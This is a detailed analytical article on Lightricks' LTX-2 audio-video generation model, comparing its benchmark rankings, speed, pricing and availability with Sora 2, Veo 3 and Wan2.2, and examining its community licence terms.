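The voters in November 2025 judged only the picture. Lightricks' *Artificial Analysis Ranks LTX-2 Among Top AI Video Models* (2025), a press release from the day before, describes the ranking as "video-only" and the results as preliminary. It also announces that Lightricks had engaged Artificial Analysis to test its models before launch. The two companies therefore had a business relationship, though voters didn't know whose clips they were watching.

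The ranking shows that LTX-2's picture was competitive. HaCohen and colleagues also take it as evidence that training on sound didn't harm the picture, but to test that, they would have to compare LTX-2 with the silent model they started from.

Artificial Analysis now has separate leaderboards for video with sound, where voters wear headphones and judge the soundtrack too. The company evens out the loudness of the clips so that louder ones have no advantage. The two hosted versions of LTX-2 were near the bottom of the 23 entries in the June 2026 edition of its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. The last column shows how often voters would be expected to prefer LTX-2 Fast to each of the others, based on the formula above.

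| Model | Rating with sound | Votes for LTX-2 Fast against it |
|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 1,094 | 28% |
| Sora 2 (December 2025) | 1,080 | 30% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1,072 | 31% |
| LTX-2.3 Fast | 976 | 43% |
| LTX-2 Fast | 929 | – |
| LTX-2 Pro | 904 | 54% |

This is the best evidence against "comparable". Veo 3.1 is newer than the Veo 3 in Lightricks' study, but Sora 2 Pro came out in September 2025, and LTX-2 had beaten it on the silent board. Sound may not be the only reason for the reversal, since the voters and prompts may also have changed by June. LTX-2 Pro was still the highest-rated open-weight text-to-video model on the silent board that month, at 1,134, although the overall leader had 1,357.

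### Is the downloaded model as good as the ranked one?

The version of LTX-2 that Artificial Analysis ranked in November 2025 was probably not the same as either of the models people can now download. Artificial Analysis tests services that customers reach over the internet, and nobody outside Lightricks could download LTX-2 at the time. The ranked entry was LTX-2 Pro, one of two hosted versions; the other is Fast. Lightricks offers a full model and a distilled one for download, and neither is called Pro or Fast. Mordi, who summarised the rankings for the news site AIgazine, writes that the hosted versions include extra improvements to the generation process, but doesn't list them.

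A different voting site, Arena, did rank the 19-billion-parameter model under its own name. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), a collection of such rankings, lists LTX-2 as 29th of 33 text-to-video models in February, with a rating of 1,110. Wan2.2 had 1,130 and Veo 3.1 had 1,392. By contrast, Mordi reports that LTX-2 Pro was ahead of Wan2.2 on Artificial Analysis' silent board, with 1,198 to 1,130.

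The hosted model should therefore win about 60% of votes against Wan2.2, and the downloadable one about 47%. The two sites have different voters and prompts, which could explain some of the gap. Still, people who choose LTX-2 because of its November ranking will probably get lower quality when they run it at home.

### T2AV-Compass and the case for joint generation

*T2AV-Compass* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 systems on 500 difficult prompts. The researchers took 400 prompts from online collections, had a language model add detail, and edited the results by hand. The other 100 describe real YouTube clips. Two of the 13 researchers work on Kling, a commercial rival of LTX-2, which could have biased the results, though Kling didn't come first overall.

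Their test includes several two-stage systems, in which one model makes a silent video and another adds sound. The most relevant one pairs Wan2.2 with Hunyuan-Foley, a model that generates sound effects for finished video. In the next table, lower is better for timing error, and higher is better for every other column.

| System | Timing error | Lip-sync score | Match between sound and picture | Technical picture quality |
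|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 0.678 | 1.509 | 0.286 | 13.39 |
| Wan2.2 + Hunyuan-Foley | 0.794 | no speech | 0.258 | 13.43 |
| Sora 2 | 0.810 | 1.331 | 0.242 | 7.57 |
| LTX-2 | 0.876 | 1.339 | 0.185 | 7.16 |

The timing error is the gap between an event in the picture and its sound, such as the woman's heel touching the pavement and the click. An automatic tool measures this gap, and on a sample of clips its results agreed closely with the ratings of five people.

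This result shows that a two-stage system can do better than LTX-2, at least for timing, which counts against HaCohen and colleagues' claim that two-stage generation is inherently worse.

But the result doesn't show that two stages are better, because the other three video-first systems in the test did slightly worse than LTX-2, with errors of 0.889 to 0.943. Hunyuan-Foley's error rose from 0.794 to 0.892 when Cao and colleagues paired it with a different video model, HunyuanVideo 1.5. That change is larger than the gap between LTX-2 and the best pair, so the choice of video model matters a lot, perhaps because clear, distinct movements are easier to match with sounds.

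A second benchmark, *AVGen-Bench* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2026), used the same timing tool on other prompts and measured the same average error, 0.23 seconds, for LTX-2 and for Wan2.2 with Hunyuan-Foley.

The timing error also misses most of what joint generation is supposed to improve. It doesn't measure whether the voice has the right echo for a glass bus shelter, and a wrong sound at the right moment could still score well. Most importantly, it doesn't include speech from the two-stage pair, because Hunyuan-Foley can't produce any, so the woman in the street clip would move her lips in silence. LTX-2 can give her a voice, and its lip-sync score is about the same as Sora 2's but below Veo 3.1's.

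The third column compares the content of the sound with that of the picture, and LTX-2 scores well below the two-stage pair. This gap is harder to excuse, because speech can't be the whole explanation. Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 also generate speech, and they scored higher than LTX-2.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of joint generation, because the systems also differ in size, training data and compression. A cleaner test would use LTX-2 for both methods, generating some clips jointly and others as silent video with sound added afterwards. The closest test so far is the ID-LoRA experiment, in which cloning the voice separately and then generating the video with LTX-2 gave worse lip movements than joint generation. The evidence for joint generation is therefore fairly good for speech, but its benefit for sound effects is unproven.

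### What the AI judge found

Cao and colleagues also turned each prompt into a checklist and had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can process video and sound, score every clip. The first two columns show how well each system followed the prompt.

| System | Picture instructions | Sound instructions | Picture realism | Sound realism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 76.2 | 67.9 | 87.1 | 50.0 | 70.3 |
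| Sora 2 | 74.9 | 72.9 | 85.5 | 46.0 | 69.8 |
| LTX-2 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 90.0 | 36.2 | 63.7 |
| Wan2.2 + Hunyuan-Foley | 64.5 | 37.1 | 89.6 | 41.3 | 58.1 |

LTX-2 has the highest average score of any open system in the test. Ovi averages 51.1, which supports Lightricks' claim that LTX-2 is well ahead of it. LTX-2's lead over the two-stage pair comes entirely from the sound instructions, many of which require speech.

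For speech alone, LTX-2 scored 80.03, slightly above Veo 3.1 at 79.39. For sound effects it scored 41.67, below Veo 3.1 at 57.98 and the two-stage pair of Wan2.2 and a separate sound model at 48.35. LTX-2 is therefore a good choice for talking characters, but the two-stage pair might be better for effects such as rain, footsteps and breaking glass.

LTX-2 has the highest score of all 15 systems for picture realism but the second lowest for technical picture quality. For realism, the judge looked for smooth movement, intact bodies and objects that don't vanish. The technical score drops when a picture is noisy or blurred. A soft but steady picture would therefore do well on realism and badly on technical quality, which fits Farbman's admission that early versions made hair and edges too soft.

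Some of the realism may also come from a lack of difficult movement, because a person who hardly moves is easier to generate without distortion. LTX-2 scored 51.85 for carrying out the movements in the prompt, against 67.48 for Veo 3.1. It followed camera directions better than Veo 3.1, scoring 68.87 against 52.50.

The judge's scores are more trustworthy for pictures than for sound. Cao and colleagues compared them with people's scores on 50 prompts and five systems, none of which was LTX-2. On a five-point scale, the judge differed from the average human score for picture realism by 0.94 points, about as much as two people differed from each other. For sound realism, the judge differed from the average human score by 1.42 points, while two people differed from each other by 1.04.

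### Speech, lettering, music and physics in AVGen-Bench

Zhou and colleagues wrote 235 prompts for realistic jobs such as advertisements, cooking lessons and chemistry demonstrations. They ran the official LTX-2 weights with the recommended settings and made 10-second clips at 720p, so their results should be closer to what people get at home. Scores in the next table are out of 100, except for natural motion, which is out of 5.

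| Test | LTX-2 | LTX-2.3 | Veo 3.1 (quality version) | Sora 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 87.07 | 86.66 | 96.09 | 88.63 |
| Lettering in the scene | 24.76 | 54.17 | 76.53 | 74.84 |
| Musical pitch | 5.75 | 1.38 | 5.00 | 7.81 |
| Natural motion | 4.05 | 3.99 | 3.74 | 4.05 |
| Correct physical outcome | 60.20 | 64.31 | 68.53 | 78.95 |

To score speech, the researchers transcribed it automatically and had a language model compare the transcript with the prompt. LTX-2 scored close to Sora 2. Its main weakness was with prompts that call for speech but don't give the words, where it often produced gibberish. Writing out the woman's line, "The last bus has gone," should avoid this, although even good models sometimes drop words from long dialogue.

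Lettering was LTX-2's clearest weakness compared with Veo 3.1 and Sora 2. In the street clip, the name on the bus stop would probably be wrong or unreadable. LTX-2.3 scored more than twice as high with the same strong video compression, so compression alone doesn't explain the weakness. The rebuilt VAE, the larger text connector or better training data must have made most of the difference.

LTX-2.3 still can't render long passages of text. *VTR-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on scenes that required about 100 words and symbols of text, on things such as posters and screens. LTX-2.3's word errors, measured as a share of the text with a maximum of 1, came to 0.996, so almost nothing was right. MiniMax H3, a newer open-weight model, scored 0.447, and the closed model Wan 3.0 scored 0.250. The researchers ran LTX-2.3 at only 768 by 512 pixels, which makes small letters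 harder, but Kling 3.0 did almost as badly at 720p, with a score of 0.979.

The pitch test used prompts that specify notes, such as a C major scale on a piano, and every system scored below 12 out of 100. The models can imitate the sound of the instrument, but the notes are more or less random. The order of the models in that row means little, because LTX-2's score ranged from 5.88 to 8.82 when Zhou and colleagues scored the same clips three more times.

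Two scores measured physics. The score for natural motion drops when movement is jerky or impossible, and LTX-2 tied with Sora 2 for the best result of all 12 systems. The other score depends on whether the outcome is physically correct. For example, a prompt might describe someone dropping sodium into water without saying that the metal should float. Almost none of the models showed it floating, and it often sank or changed colour instead. LTX-2 was well behind Sora 2 on this second score.

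LTX-2 ranked ninth of the 12 systems overall. Its visual quality was the lowest, consistent with its poor technical score in T2AV-Compass. Its lip movements were out of sync with speech by an average of 4.76 frames, about a fifth of a second at 25 frames per second. LTX-2.3 reduced this to 2.00 frames, the best result in the test, but its timing error for sounds in general rose from 0.23 to 0.36 seconds.

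### The limits Lightricks admits

HaCohen and colleagues acknowledge that speech is weaker in rarer languages, that clips can drift after about 20 seconds, and that lines sometimes go to the wrong character. Neither benchmark scores misassigned lines separately, so it is unclear how common they are.

These tests also don't show how good a full 20-second clip is, because Zhou and colleagues limited LTX-2 to 10 seconds and Artificial Analysis uses the same length. Drift could well begin within 20 seconds, but nobody has published a measurement of when it starts.

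The warning in Lightricks' model card about poorer audio without speech is better supported. T2AV-Compass gave LTX-2 a low score for sound effects, and human raters in the ID-LoRA study found its action sounds only slightly better than Kling's.

According to the LTX-2 paper, the model also relies on a language model to plan a coherent story in the prompt, but this may not be enough. Cao and colleagues found that LTX-2 failed 80% of the time when prompts contained four or more events. The commercial model Wan 2.6 also struggled with these prompts, failing 63% of the time. A user of LTX-2 would do better to split such a story into several clips.

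### Where LTX-2.3 and LTX-2.5 rank now

Each new version has improved on the last. The August 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* rated LTX-2 Fast at 929, LTX-2.3 Fast at 955 and LTX-2.5 Fast at 1,043. By those ratings, voters should prefer LTX-2.5 Fast to LTX-2 Fast about two times in three. The Pro versions cost more but rated no better than the Fast ones, and two of the three were clearly worse.

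Other open-weight models have improved faster. MiniMax's H3, released in July 2026, now has the highest rating of any open-weight model, about 220 points above LTX-2.5. The next table gives late November ratings for video with sound from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)* and *AA-Video-I2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*. Both leaderboards are scaled so that the closed model Kling 3.0 scores 1,000.

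| Open-weight model | From text | From a picture |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 | 1,159 | 1,133 |
| Pika H3 Flex | 1,124 | not listed |
| Hyperflow H3 | not listed | 1,120 |
| LTX-2.5 Fast | 939 | 912 |
| LTX-2.5 Pro | 938 | 911 |
| LTX-2.3 Pro | 885 | 840 |
| LTX-2.3 Fast | 836 | 832 |

LTX-2.5 should win only about 22% of votes against MiniMax H3. Other companies already seem to be building on H3, judging by the names of the Pika and Hyperflow models.

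The best closed models are roughly level with H3. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, an October board that included closed models and used an older set of prompts, H3 scored 1,140, and FLUX 3 Max and Seedance 2.5 each scored 1,138. Veo 3.1, the leading model a year earlier, had fallen to 13th with 1,028. Judging by price and release date, the entries in 19th and 21st place out of 23 appear to be LTX-2.5 Fast and Pro, with 984 and 958. LTX-2.5 Fast is fairly close to Veo 3.1 and should win about 44% of votes against it, but both are well behind the leaders.

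The top of the table is still changing. *Seedance 2.5 级别，价格只要 1/10，我们实测了计划开源的 MAGI-2* (Zhang, 2026) reported on 25 November that Sand.ai's MAGI-2 had taken first place for video from a picture. Sand.ai plans to publish the weights, but MAGI-2 has 480 billion parameters, about 22 times as many as LTX-2.5. Even at 4 bits each, they would take up 240 GB, far more than any home graphics card can hold.

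## Speed, length, price and access beside Sora 2, Veo 3 and Wan2.2

This table shows what LTX-2 and three of its best-known rivals offered in January 2026, when Lightricks released the weights.

| | LTX-2 | Sora 2 | Veo 3 | Wan2.2-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Longest clip | 20 seconds | 12 seconds through the API, 15 or 25 in the app | 8 seconds | About 5 seconds |
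| Highest resolution | 4K on the hosted service | 720p, or 1792 × 1024 with Pro | 1080p | 720p |
| Weights | Open | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Licence | Free below $10 million in revenue | Hosted service only | Hosted service only | Apache 2.0, with no revenue limit |
| Price per second | $0.04 to $0.24 | $0.10, or $0.30 to $0.50 with Pro | $0.40, or $0.15 with Fast | Depends on the host |

LTX-2 is the only one of the four models with both sound and open weights. Its prices here come from an earlier edition of LTX's *Pricing*. That edition also lists LTX-2.3, so it dates from March 2026 or later, and the prices in January may have been slightly different.

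### How long a clip can be

HaCohen and colleagues write that LTX-2's 20-second maximum is longer than that of any existing alternative, and give limits of 16 seconds for Sora 2 and 12 seconds for Veo 3. Neither figure matches the maximum clip length that OpenAI or Google offered at the time.

OpenAI opened its Sora 2 API in October 2025 with clips of up to 12 seconds, according to Neowin's *OpenAI makes Sora 2 models available to developers via API*. eWeek's *Sora 2 Update* reported that OpenAI had raised the Sora app's limit from 10 seconds to 15 for everyone, and to 25 for ChatGPT Pro subscribers on the website. Some Sora users could therefore make longer clips than LTX-2 could when the LTX-2 paper came out.

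Sora 2's API began offering longer clips on 12 March 2026, according to TechInformed. OpenAI's *Video generation with Sora* lists the new lengths as 16 and 20 seconds, and the 20-second option matched LTX-2's limit. Users could also extend a finished Sora clip up to six times, to a total of two minutes.

The paper's figure for Veo 3 is too high, since the model made clips of up to eight seconds. Google kept that limit for a later budget model, Veo 3.1 Lite, which offers a choice of four, six or eight seconds, according to *Build with Veo 3.1 Lite, our most cost-effective video generation model*.

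On the hosted service, LTX-2 could generate 20-second videos only with the fast version at 1080p and 25 frames per second. People who run the downloaded weights have no fixed length limit, but memory and drift limit length in practice.

### The speed test on an H100

HaCohen and colleagues compared the speed of LTX-2 and Wan2.2-14B by timing a single denoising step on an NVIDIA H100. Both models generated 121 frames at 720p, with guidance off, so each network ran once. LTX-2 took 1.22 seconds for picture and sound together, and Wan2.2 took 22.30 seconds for the picture alone, which makes LTX-2 about 18 times as fast.

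Most of the difference comes from video compression. In Wan2.2-14B, one token covers 16 by 16 pixels and 4 frames. For a clip of 1280 by 704 pixels, it has 1 + 120/4 = 31 latent frames, each 80 tokens wide and 44 high:

31 × 80 × 44 = 109,120 tokens

LTX-2 needs 14,080 tokens for the same clip, so Wan2.2 uses 7.75 times as many. The work of multiplying tokens by the stored weights grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so Wan2.2 does 7.75 times as much of it. The work of comparing tokens with one another in self-attention grows with the square of that number, so Wan2.2 does about 60 times as much. The measured 18-fold gap lies between these two figures, as expected.

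The sizes of the networks allow a closer estimate. Multiplying N tokens by P weights takes about 2PN operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. Self-attention takes about 4N²d operations in each block, where d is the width of a token. LTX-2's video stream has about 13 billion weights in 48 blocks with a width of 4,096. Wan2.2-14B has 14 billion weights in 40 blocks with a width of 5,120.

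| Operations in one step, in trillions | LTX-2 | Wan2.2-14B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing tokens in self-attention | 156 | 9,750 | 63 |
| Multiplying tokens by weights | 366 | 3,060 | 8 |
| Total | 522 | 12,810 | 25 |

An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. Wan2.2 would have used 58% of that capacity and LTX-2 43%, both believable for real software. LTX-2 probably uses the chip less fully because it runs more small computations, such as processing an audio stream of only 121 tokens. This would explain why the measured gap is 18-fold rather than 25-fold.

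HaCohen and colleagues add that the gap widens at higher resolutions and longer durations. The estimated ratio of operations also rises, from 25 to 35 at 1920 by 1088 pixels, because self-attention takes up a growing share of the computation as clips get larger.

### What a single step leaves out

The test used 121 frames for both models, which last 7.6 seconds at Wan2.2-14B's usual 16 frames per second but less than five at LTX-2's 25. Wan2.2 normally makes only 81 frames, which would need about half as much computation per step. For clips of about five seconds, LTX-2 is therefore closer to nine times as fast, and its movement is also smoother.

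Lightricks also chose the slower, 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 for its test. Alibaba released a 5-billion-parameter version that compresses video much more, so it needs only 27,280 tokens for the same clip. By the same arithmetic, one step takes about 547 trillion operations, almost the same as LTX-2. The larger version is a reasonable comparison because it generally makes better pictures, but the result doesn't show that LTX-2 is 18 times as fast as every Wan2.2 model.

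Ovi's video stream is based on this smaller version, which makes HaCohen and colleagues' claim that LTX-2 is faster than Ovi somewhat doubtful. They give no timing for Ovi, and at equal size the difference in speed is probably small.

Generation time also depends on the number of steps, so the next table multiplies the measured times by the number of times each network has to run. Wan2.2's standard settings are 40 steps with two evaluations each, the same as in Lightricks' example at release. Lightricks' later example uses four evaluations per step. Outside developers have distilled Wan2.2 to four steps, and that version is the fair comparison for the distilled LTX-2.

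| Recipe | LTX-2 | Wan2.2-14B | LTX-2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps, text guidance only | 98 seconds | 30 minutes | 18 times |
| 40 steps, with all of LTX-2's guidance | 195 seconds | 30 minutes | 9 times |
| Distilled versions | 10 seconds | 89 seconds | 9 times |

These times are for denoising at full size. Lightricks' two-stage process would be faster because most of its steps run at half the width and height.

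The figures also exclude the time spent encoding the prompt and decoding the video. Those steps add little to 30 minutes of denoising, but they could easily double a 10-second total. For the distilled models, the lead in finished clips per hour may therefore be well below ninefold.

Speed is only useful if the clips are good enough, and HaCohen and colleagues don't compare quality at equal time. Voters on Arena slightly preferred Wan2.2's silent video to the downloadable LTX-2's, but someone using LTX-2 could make at least nine clips in the time Wan2.2 takes to make one, and keep the best. A test comparing that clip with Wan2.2's would be more useful to most people than the time for one step, and I expect LTX-2 would do well.

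### LTX-2.5 on data-centre hardware

Lightricks has advertised LTX-2's speed since announcing the model. SiliconANGLE's *Lightricks hits the accelerator, generating video clips in just five seconds* (2025) reported the company's claim that the hosted model could make a six-second clip in as little as five seconds, compared with one to two minutes for Sora 2.

According to the company's timings for LTX-2.5, two NVIDIA GB200 processors can generate a 10-second 720p clip from a picture in 6.8 seconds, which is faster than playback (van Weelie, 2026, *LTX releases LTX-2.5*). GMagazine lists this timing alongside the company's figures for other models.

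| System | Time for a 10-second clip |
|---|---|
| LTX-2.5 on two GB200s | 6.8 seconds |
| LTX-2.5 through LTX's API | 23.7 seconds |
| Gemini Omni Flash, Grok 1.5 and Veo 3.1 | 52 to 70 seconds |
| Seedance 2.0 | 196 seconds |
| FLUX 3 | 259 seconds |
| Seedance 2.5 | 317 seconds |
| Kling 3.0 Pro | 398 seconds |

GMagazine concludes that LTX-2.5 is 7.6 times as fast as the nearest closed model. That figure compares LTX-2.5 running on two very expensive processors reserved for one job with a rival's online service, which may have a queue. When both run as online services, LTX-2.5 takes 23.7 seconds and the fastest rival takes 52, so LTX-2.5 is about 2.2 times as fast. Seedance 2.5 takes 13 times as long as LTX-2.5's API but ranks far above it in quality.

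The API time also suggests that the newer model is slower, at 2.4 seconds of waiting per second of video, compared with the 0.8 seconds claimed for LTX-2 in October 2025. That claim was a best case and may have been for a lower resolution, so the real difference could be smaller.

### What the hosted services charged

LTX-2, Sora 2 and Veo 3 could all make an eight-second clip, which makes their prices easy to compare.

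| Model | Resolution | Price per second | Eight-second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-2 Fast | 1080p | $0.04 | $0.32 |
| LTX-2 Pro | 1080p | $0.06 | $0.48 |
| Sora 2 | 720p | $0.10 | $0.80 |
| Veo 3 Fast | 1080p | $0.15 | $1.20 |
| Veo 3 | 1080p | $0.40 | $3.20 |
| Sora 2 Pro | 1792 × 1024 | $0.50 | $4.00 |

The Sora prices come from OpenAI's *Sora 2* and *Sora 2 Pro*. The Veo prices date from September 2025, when Google cut its per-second prices from $0.75 for Veo 3 and $0.40 for Veo 3 Fast (The Decoder, 2025). Google added 1080p output at the same time.

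At launch, Lightricks claimed that LTX-2 was up to 50% cheaper than competing models, according to AI News. On these prices, the saving was even larger. LTX-2 Fast cost 60% less than Sora 2, while producing video at a higher resolution, and 90% less than Veo 3. But viewers preferred the clips from Sora 2 and Veo 3, so the lower price was most useful for drafts and for jobs where LTX-2's quality was good enough.

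Much of this price advantage has since disappeared. In the current edition of LTX's *Pricing*, LTX-2.3 Fast costs $0.06 per second at 1080p, up from $0.04 in the earlier edition. LTX-2.5 Fast costs $0.13 and LTX-2.5 Pro $0.17. At 720p, LTX-2.5 Fast costs $0.09, close to the $0.10 Google Cloud charges for Gemini Omni Flash, one of Google's newer video models. LTX-2.3 Fast is still cheaper, at $0.03.

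### Renting or owning a card

Because LTX-2's weights are open, people can pay for hardware instead of paying by the second. They can use the H100 test to estimate the hardware cost.

If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, denoising the five-second street clip at 720p with LTX-2's original recipe takes 98 seconds and costs about 8 cents, or 1.7 cents per second of video. A five-second clip from Wan2.2-14B, with its usual 81 frames and 40 steps, would take about 15 minutes and cost 76 cents. That is 15 cents per second, more than OpenAI charged for Sora 2 with sound, even though Wan2.2's weights are free. The four-step version of Wan2.2 is far cheaper.

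Wan2.2-14B also takes more memory than a single 14-billion-parameter network because it has two of about that size, one for the noisy early steps and one for the later ones. Only one works at a time, but together they take about 54 GB at 16 bits, compared with 37.8 GB for LTX-2's transformer.

The best figures for a home graphics card are for LTX-2.5. One owner of an RTX 5090 made a 15-second clip at 720p in about three minutes. LTX charges $1.35 for a clip of that size and length from LTX-2.5 Fast, while the electricity for three minutes costs less than a cent. If the card costs $2,000, roughly its launch price, it pays for itself after about 1,480 clips. Those clips add up to a little over six hours of video and take 74 hours to generate.

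Few hobbyists will make that much finished video, but failed attempts also count toward the total. Dora (2026), in *LTX-2.3 Pricing*, a post for the hosting company WaveSpeed, budgets for a 12-second clip that has to be made twice because the first attempt missed the brief. With LTX-2.3 Fast at 1080p, the two attempts now cost $1.44. A user who throws away nine clips out of ten recovers the cost of the RTX 5090 after about 37 minutes of usable video.

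The calculation leaves out the price of the rest of the computer and the time spent fixing crashes. It also assumes local clips are as good as hosted ones, which is uncertain. The hosted service is clearly cheaper for someone who makes a few clips a month. Someone who already has a suitable graphics card for gaming has little reason to pay for the hosted service, unless they need 4K or the Pro version.

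### Which of the rivals are still available

Sora 2 is no longer available. OpenAI closed the app and website on 26 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, and shut down the API on 24 September without offering a direct replacement. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of computing power, which OpenAI wanted for other products. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* suggests the company may bring it back.

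Even while it was running, Sora's API rejected input pictures that contained human faces, so customers could not use a photograph of an actor as the first frame of the street clip.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni* still lists Veo among the company's specialised models, but Google's newest video models belong to the Gemini Omni family. Google released Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash on 27 August 2026, and Nangia and Fortin (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, say it gives developers more creative controls. Version 1.2 followed on 5 November. It makes clips of up to 15 seconds, 50% longer than before, and lets users edit a clip through a conversation (Oberoi, 2026, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). LTX-2.5 Fast still makes longer clips, at 20 seconds. Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan can use Omni 1.2 in the Gemini app, and others can try some of its features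 for free in Flow and Google Vids.

Alibaba moved away from open releases of Wan after version 2.2. HaCohen and colleagues describe Wan 2.5, which added sound and 10-second clips, as open source, but Alibaba offered it only as a hosted service at the time. Cao and colleagues classed Wan 2.6 as a commercial model, and Huang and colleagues classed Wan 3.0 as closed. People can still download Wan2.2 and use it under the Apache licence, but it lacks the later versions' improvements.

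LTX has continued to publish weights but, like OpenAI, it retires old hosted models. It removed LTX-2 from its API in August 2026. On 28 October it retired the first version of the API, so customers had to switch their software to the new one, as LTX had warned in September. People can still run LTX-2 from downloaded weights, whereas OpenAI's customers can no longer use Sora 2 at all.

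## What the licence allows and how misuse is handled

The licence determines how long people can keep using the downloaded weights, and for what. Most individuals and small companies pay nothing, but everyone must follow 20 restrictions, some of them surprisingly broad.

### What Lightricks released and what it kept

| Part of LTX-2 | Released in January 2026? |
|---|---|
| Weights of the full and distilled models | Yes |
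| Upscalers and several LoRAs | Yes |
| Code for running the model | Yes |
| Code for fine-tuning it | Yes |
| Code for training it from scratch | None on the model card |
| Training clips and captions | No |

The model card from Lightricks lists three code packages. One defines the network, one runs it, and the third, the trainer, adapts the finished model to new examples. The card doesn't list the JAX software that Lightricks probably used for the original training. When GamesBeat reported that the release included full access to training code, it most likely meant the trainer.

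The licence also mentions "optimizer states", the extra numbers engineers need to resume a training run where it stopped, but the model card lists none.

Lightricks did not release its datasets. In the licence, Lightricks defines "Data" as material from the dataset used to train or evaluate the model, and expressly leaves it unlicensed. The trainer may have caused some confusion, because Johnson lists "multimodal data pipelines" among its parts, but these are tools for preparing the user's own clips.

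Users download Gemma 3, the text encoder, separately from Google, under Google's own terms.

### Who has to pay

The LTX-2 Community License requires any person or organisation with annual revenue of at least $10 million to buy a paid licence. The revenue of all companies under common control is counted together. LTX confirms on its licensing page that the limit applies to a company's total revenue, however little of it comes from work with the model.

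Under the original licence, one company controlled another if it owned more than half of the voting shares or had the power to direct its management. Lightricks later changed "more than fifty percent" to "fifty percent (50%) or more", according to Hugging Face's *Update LICENSE*. The change matters for joint ventures that two companies own equally. Both versions are dated 5 January 2026. The licence has no clause about changing its terms, and anyone who relies on it would do well to save a copy with the weights.

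A company that should have paid for a licence but didn't owes the unpaid fees plus damages of twice that amount. If a year's licence would have cost $50,000, the company would owe $150,000 in total. Lightricks decides how much the unpaid fees were. LTX's licensing page lists no prices, but offers a choice between a fixed price and a charge per clip.

The licence is less clear about large organisations that don't use the model commercially. One sentence requires them to have a paid licence for any use, while the next penalises only commercial use. HS. Choi, affiliated with a public university in Japan, asked about this in *Clarification on LTX-2 Community License applicability to a public university*. The LTX team replied that non-commercial research on the university's own computers was free, whatever the university's budget, and that volunteers in a supervised experiment could type prompts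 themselves. It said the university would need a paid licence if the work later earned money, moved into production, served end users or helped to train a commercial model.

Large companies get no such assurance. A user called centerV asked about four or five people at a larger company who wanted to try out camera movements on a local computer, without fine-tuning the model or showing the clips to customers. The reply referred centerV to the licensing team and didn't say whether this use would be free.

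### A freelancer and a studio owned by a large group

Suppose a freelancer who earns $80,000 a year uses LTX-2 at home to make the street clip as an advertisement for a supermarket chain. The freelancer pays nothing for the model and may charge for the work. Lightricks claims no rights in the clip, but copyright law may not protect it from copying by others, because a machine generated it. The US Copyright Office, for example, requires human authorship.

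The freelancer has to disclose that a machine made the clip. Lightricks gives no guarantee that clips don't infringe other people's rights, so the freelancer has to deal with the claim if a film company says this one copies its work.

The supermarket's revenue is far above $10 million, but it probably doesn't need a licence to show the finished advertisement, because it isn't running the model. If the freelancer also hands over a LoRA trained on the supermarket's products, the supermarket would need a paid licence to use it, because a LoRA works only with the model and counts as a derivative of it.

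A studio with 12 employees and $3 million in revenue is well under the limit on its own. But if a media group with $500 million in revenue owns 60% of the studio, the licence counts the two together, so the studio has to pay. If the group owned exactly 50%, whether the studio had to pay could depend on which version of the licence applied. If the group owned 30% and had no power to direct the studio, the studio could probably use the model for free.

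The studio can test the model with LTX's engineers in a 30-day pilot before buying a licence. It could also use the hosted service instead of buying one. Lightricks' *Who owns the content I create with LTX?* says that API customers pay for each clip and may use it commercially, with no revenue limit. The hosted service is likely to be simpler for a few clips a month. A studio that wants to keep unreleased footage on its own computers, or train LoRAs on it, has more reason to pay for the weights.

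### Fine-tuned models

The licence defines derivatives broadly, to include fine-tuned weights, LoRAs, models trained on LTX-2's clips to perform similarly, and new models based on its architecture. Including that last group goes beyond what copyright normally protects, since a general design isn't usually covered, but people who accept the licence may still be bound by it as a contract.

The licence doesn't require anyone to publish a derivative, but anyone who does must include the licence, mark the changed files and pass on all the restrictions. One clause requires people to distribute derivatives "exclusively" under the licence, but a later paragraph lets them add "additional or different" terms for their own changes. The most sensible reading is that they can add conditions but can't remove Lightricks' own.

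One developer, ScenemaAI, extracted the audio part of LTX-2.3, built a speech model on it and released the result under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. In *How is this MIT licensed?*, a user quoted Lightricks' definition of a derivative and asked how the model could carry an MIT licence. ScenemaAI then put the weights back under the LTX-2 licence. The rule on derivatives worked in this case because the model was public and its description named LTX-2.3 as the source.

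### Rival products and banned uses

The licence allows people to host LTX-2 as an online service, but it bans products that compete directly with Lightricks unless the maker buys a separate licence. Lightricks' own products include an online video service, so a start-up that sells clips made with LTX-2 may need a paid licence long before its revenue reaches $10 million. Lightricks' help page also mentions reselling as a reason to buy one. Farbman describes a business in which small firms pay only after they exceed that limit, but he does not mention the exception for competing products.

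Commercial users may not use LTX-2 to train other AI models, except permitted derivatives. This could affect robotics companies, which LTX now wants as customers. A start-up that uses generated clips of a robot arm to train a separate control system would probably need a paid agreement.

The licence also bans military use, weapons development and use in "nuclear industries". Taken literally, the nuclear ban would stop a civilian power station from using LTX-2 to make a safety film. Medical advice is banned too, so a hospital would have to be careful with a video about taking medicine. Users also may not "disparage" others, which could rule out much satire.

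Lightricks probably adapted much of this list from licences for other kinds of AI. The list's examples include a chatbot, a translator and a bot that writes tweets, and the licence's definition of LTX-2 begins with "large language models". Lightricks may not intend to pursue a power station for making a safety film with LTX-2, but a cautious lawyer would still want written permission.

### How the licence can end

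If a user breaks any of the rules, Lightricks can end the licence immediately by written notice. The user must then delete every copy of the model and its derivatives, and tell anyone who received a copy from them.

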